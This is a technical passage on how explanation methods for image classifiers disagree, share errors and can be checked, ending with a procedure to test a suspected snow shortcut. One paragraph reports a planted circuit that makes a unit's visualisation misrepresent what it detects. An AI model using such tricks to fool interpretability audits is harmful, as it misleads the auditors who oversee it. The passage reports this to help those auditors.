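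In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the behaviour that the prediction alone would allow. A gradient at one point is uninformative if the network could be any differentiable function, because the function can do anything elsewhere. It becomes informative if the user knows that the function's slope and curvature are small. The practical suggestion is to present an explanation together with evidence of how stable the network is around that input. They prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work, but the suggestion makes sense for images too.

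For neuron visualisation, Geirhos and colleagues proved how far the inputs that activate a unit most and least can predict its other responses. A full guarantee requires an assumption as restrictive as the unit being a straight-line function of a single input.

The four results apply to the four families as follows:

| Result | Deconvolution | Activation maps | Neuron visualisation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
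| No explanation fits every neighbourhood | No | No | No | Yes |
| Complete and linear methods may be no better than guessing | No | No | No | Only with the Shapley kernel |
| Gradients and SHAP are uninformative without limits on complexity | No | No | No | Not directly |
| Extreme inputs do not determine other responses | No | No | Yes | No |

Han and colleagues exclude the deconvnet and Grad-CAM from their framework because, they say, the output of these methods does not depend on the model. For Grad-CAM, this is hard to reconcile with the weight-randomisation checks, in which its maps changed. Excluding it is still reasonable, since Grad-CAM doesn't fit a simple model to altered images. The average of the CAM values does equal the class score, apart from the bias, but the values divide up a layer that computes only a weighted sum, so the theorem's assumption of a rich class of functions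 fails there. Deconvolution and activation maps also have proven problems of their own, as deconvolution recovers the image and activation maps highlight hidden regions.

### How practitioners handle disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two methods disagree if they name different top features (21 people), give a feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Nearly all thought that raw values from different methods could not be compared. CAM and LIME disagree about the five-pixel image by these criteria, so the disagreements the data scientists had seen probably include many in which neither method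 was wrong.

The researchers also measured disagreement on 1449 photographs with a ResNet-18. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which computes Shapley values, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in their kernels and ranked a limited number of image regions, while the two gradient methods ranked every pixel. The contrast therefore reflects the size of the features as much as the methods. The study did not include Grad-CAM, deconvolution or neuron visualisation.

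In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending as low or high. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose one method or neither. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0 per cent. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date (33 per cent) and a better match with their intuition (32 per cent). Intuition is a poor basis for choosing a method to find shortcuts, because an explanation that reveals one will usually look wrong.

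Fourteen of the participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no way to settle them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, represents 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the answers show that experienced users can lack a procedure.

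### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two methods is informative only if they could easily have given different results. CAM and Grad-CAM always show the same pattern of positive evidence at the last layer of a ResNet-50 because their formulas coincide there, so running both adds no information.

Methods with different formulas can still share an error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eight CAM variants on their network that cannot see the bottom 24 per cent of an image, using two sets of 100 images with an animal in each part. For each map, they computed the norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) in the hidden strip as a percentage of the norm of the whole map:

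| Variant | Composite photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two variants left out of the table, XGradCAM and Opti-CAM, also highlighted the strip. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM find their weights by masking the image or removing feature maps instead of using gradients, but they make the same mistake because they too apply one weight to a whole map. A user who compared these seven variants would find that they all indicate the network used an animal it cannot see. HiResCAM avoids this error, but its maps are blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, much of which the network can see.

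LIME would be a better check here. Switching off a patch inside the hidden strip never changes the score, so the patch's coefficient approaches zero with a wide kernel and enough copies. LIME's own weaknesses come from the fill, the patches and the sampling, not from the weighting of feature maps.

Other combinations of methods share errors too. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both use a backward ReLU. Nie and colleagues argue that this, together with the network's local connections, makes their pictures look recognisable whatever the class. LIME, occlusion and a deletion test may all use the same fill for the parts of the image they hide. Neuron visualisation and the photographs that most activate a unit both concentrate on its highest activations, so neither shows what the unit does at lower ones.

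Methods with little in common can agree by accident. LIME ranks the left of the five-pixel image first, as CAM does, when its fill is the patch mean, but the two methods no longer agree when the fill is 0. Agreement deserves more weight if it holds under reasonable changes to the settings.

Developers can also build agreement into a network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a training method that lets developers adjust how much explanation methods disagree. Users may find such a network more convenient, but the methods' agreement no longer independently supports what they show. Deliberate deception is also possible. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, while its neuron visualisation showed a doughnut. When they used such circuits throughout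 the last layer, top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. An outside auditor should therefore test the network on real images rather than rely on synthetic ones.

### Testing one suspected shortcut

When explanations conflict, the network itself can often settle the matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can detect whether an output depends on a feature, provided there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change. If some change of up to δ in the feature alters the output by at least ε, then n random changes within that range detect it with a probability of at least

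1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92 per cent. When ten pixels may vary together, reaching 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. Because the number of queries needed for a blind search grows so quickly, it helps to use explanations to identify one suspect change and then test it directly.

Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" and a user suspects that it relies on snow. Before looking at more heatmaps, the user should write down the prediction that replacing the snow will lower the "wolf" score and that adding snow behind a husky will raise it.

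1. Locate the evidence. Make class activation maps and LIME maps for about 20 images labelled "wolf", with and without snow, and run LIME with two fills and several random seeds. The suspicion loses its initial support if both methods consistently put the evidence on the animal and almost none on the snow. One blank map is not enough, because positive and negative evidence can cancel within a cell or patch. If only one method marks the snow, continue to the next steps.

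2. Identify the feature. Snow is also white, smooth and usually at the bottom of the picture. Rank the channels by their contribution to the "wolf" score in the snowy area, then look at synthetic images for the top channels and at photographs that activate them strongly and moderately. Next, measure their response to white walls, pale sand and snow in shadow. If they respond just as strongly to white walls, the idea that the network detects snow in particular is wrong, and the user should test brightness instead. If they respond to fur and are active over the snow only because their receptive fields reach the animal, the background explanation fails.

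3. Alter the feature in the image. Replace the snow with grass and leave the animal untouched, then add snow behind a husky that stands on grass. As a control, replace one patch of snow with different snow and one patch of grass with different grass, using the same editing tool, since editing can itself disturb the score. Record the class score as well as the probability, which also depends on the other classes. For these images, the suspicion fails if neither removing nor adding snow moves the score more than the controls do. Removing snow is not a sufficient test by itself, because another cue, such as dark pine trees, may be enough to keep the score high. It is also worth trying bare soil in place of grass, in case the network responds to the grass.

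4. Test many images. Choose wolves and huskies on different kinds of ground before seeing their heatmaps, and make the same edits to all of them. As a general claim about the network, the suspicion fails if the snow edits and the control edits produce the same average change in score and the same number of changed labels. The sample size limits how much a negative result can rule out: if no label changes in 100 images, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Unedited photographs provide a further check. A network that relies on snow should mislabel more wolves on bare ground than wolves in snow, and if it doesn't, the editing may have caused the changes in step 3.
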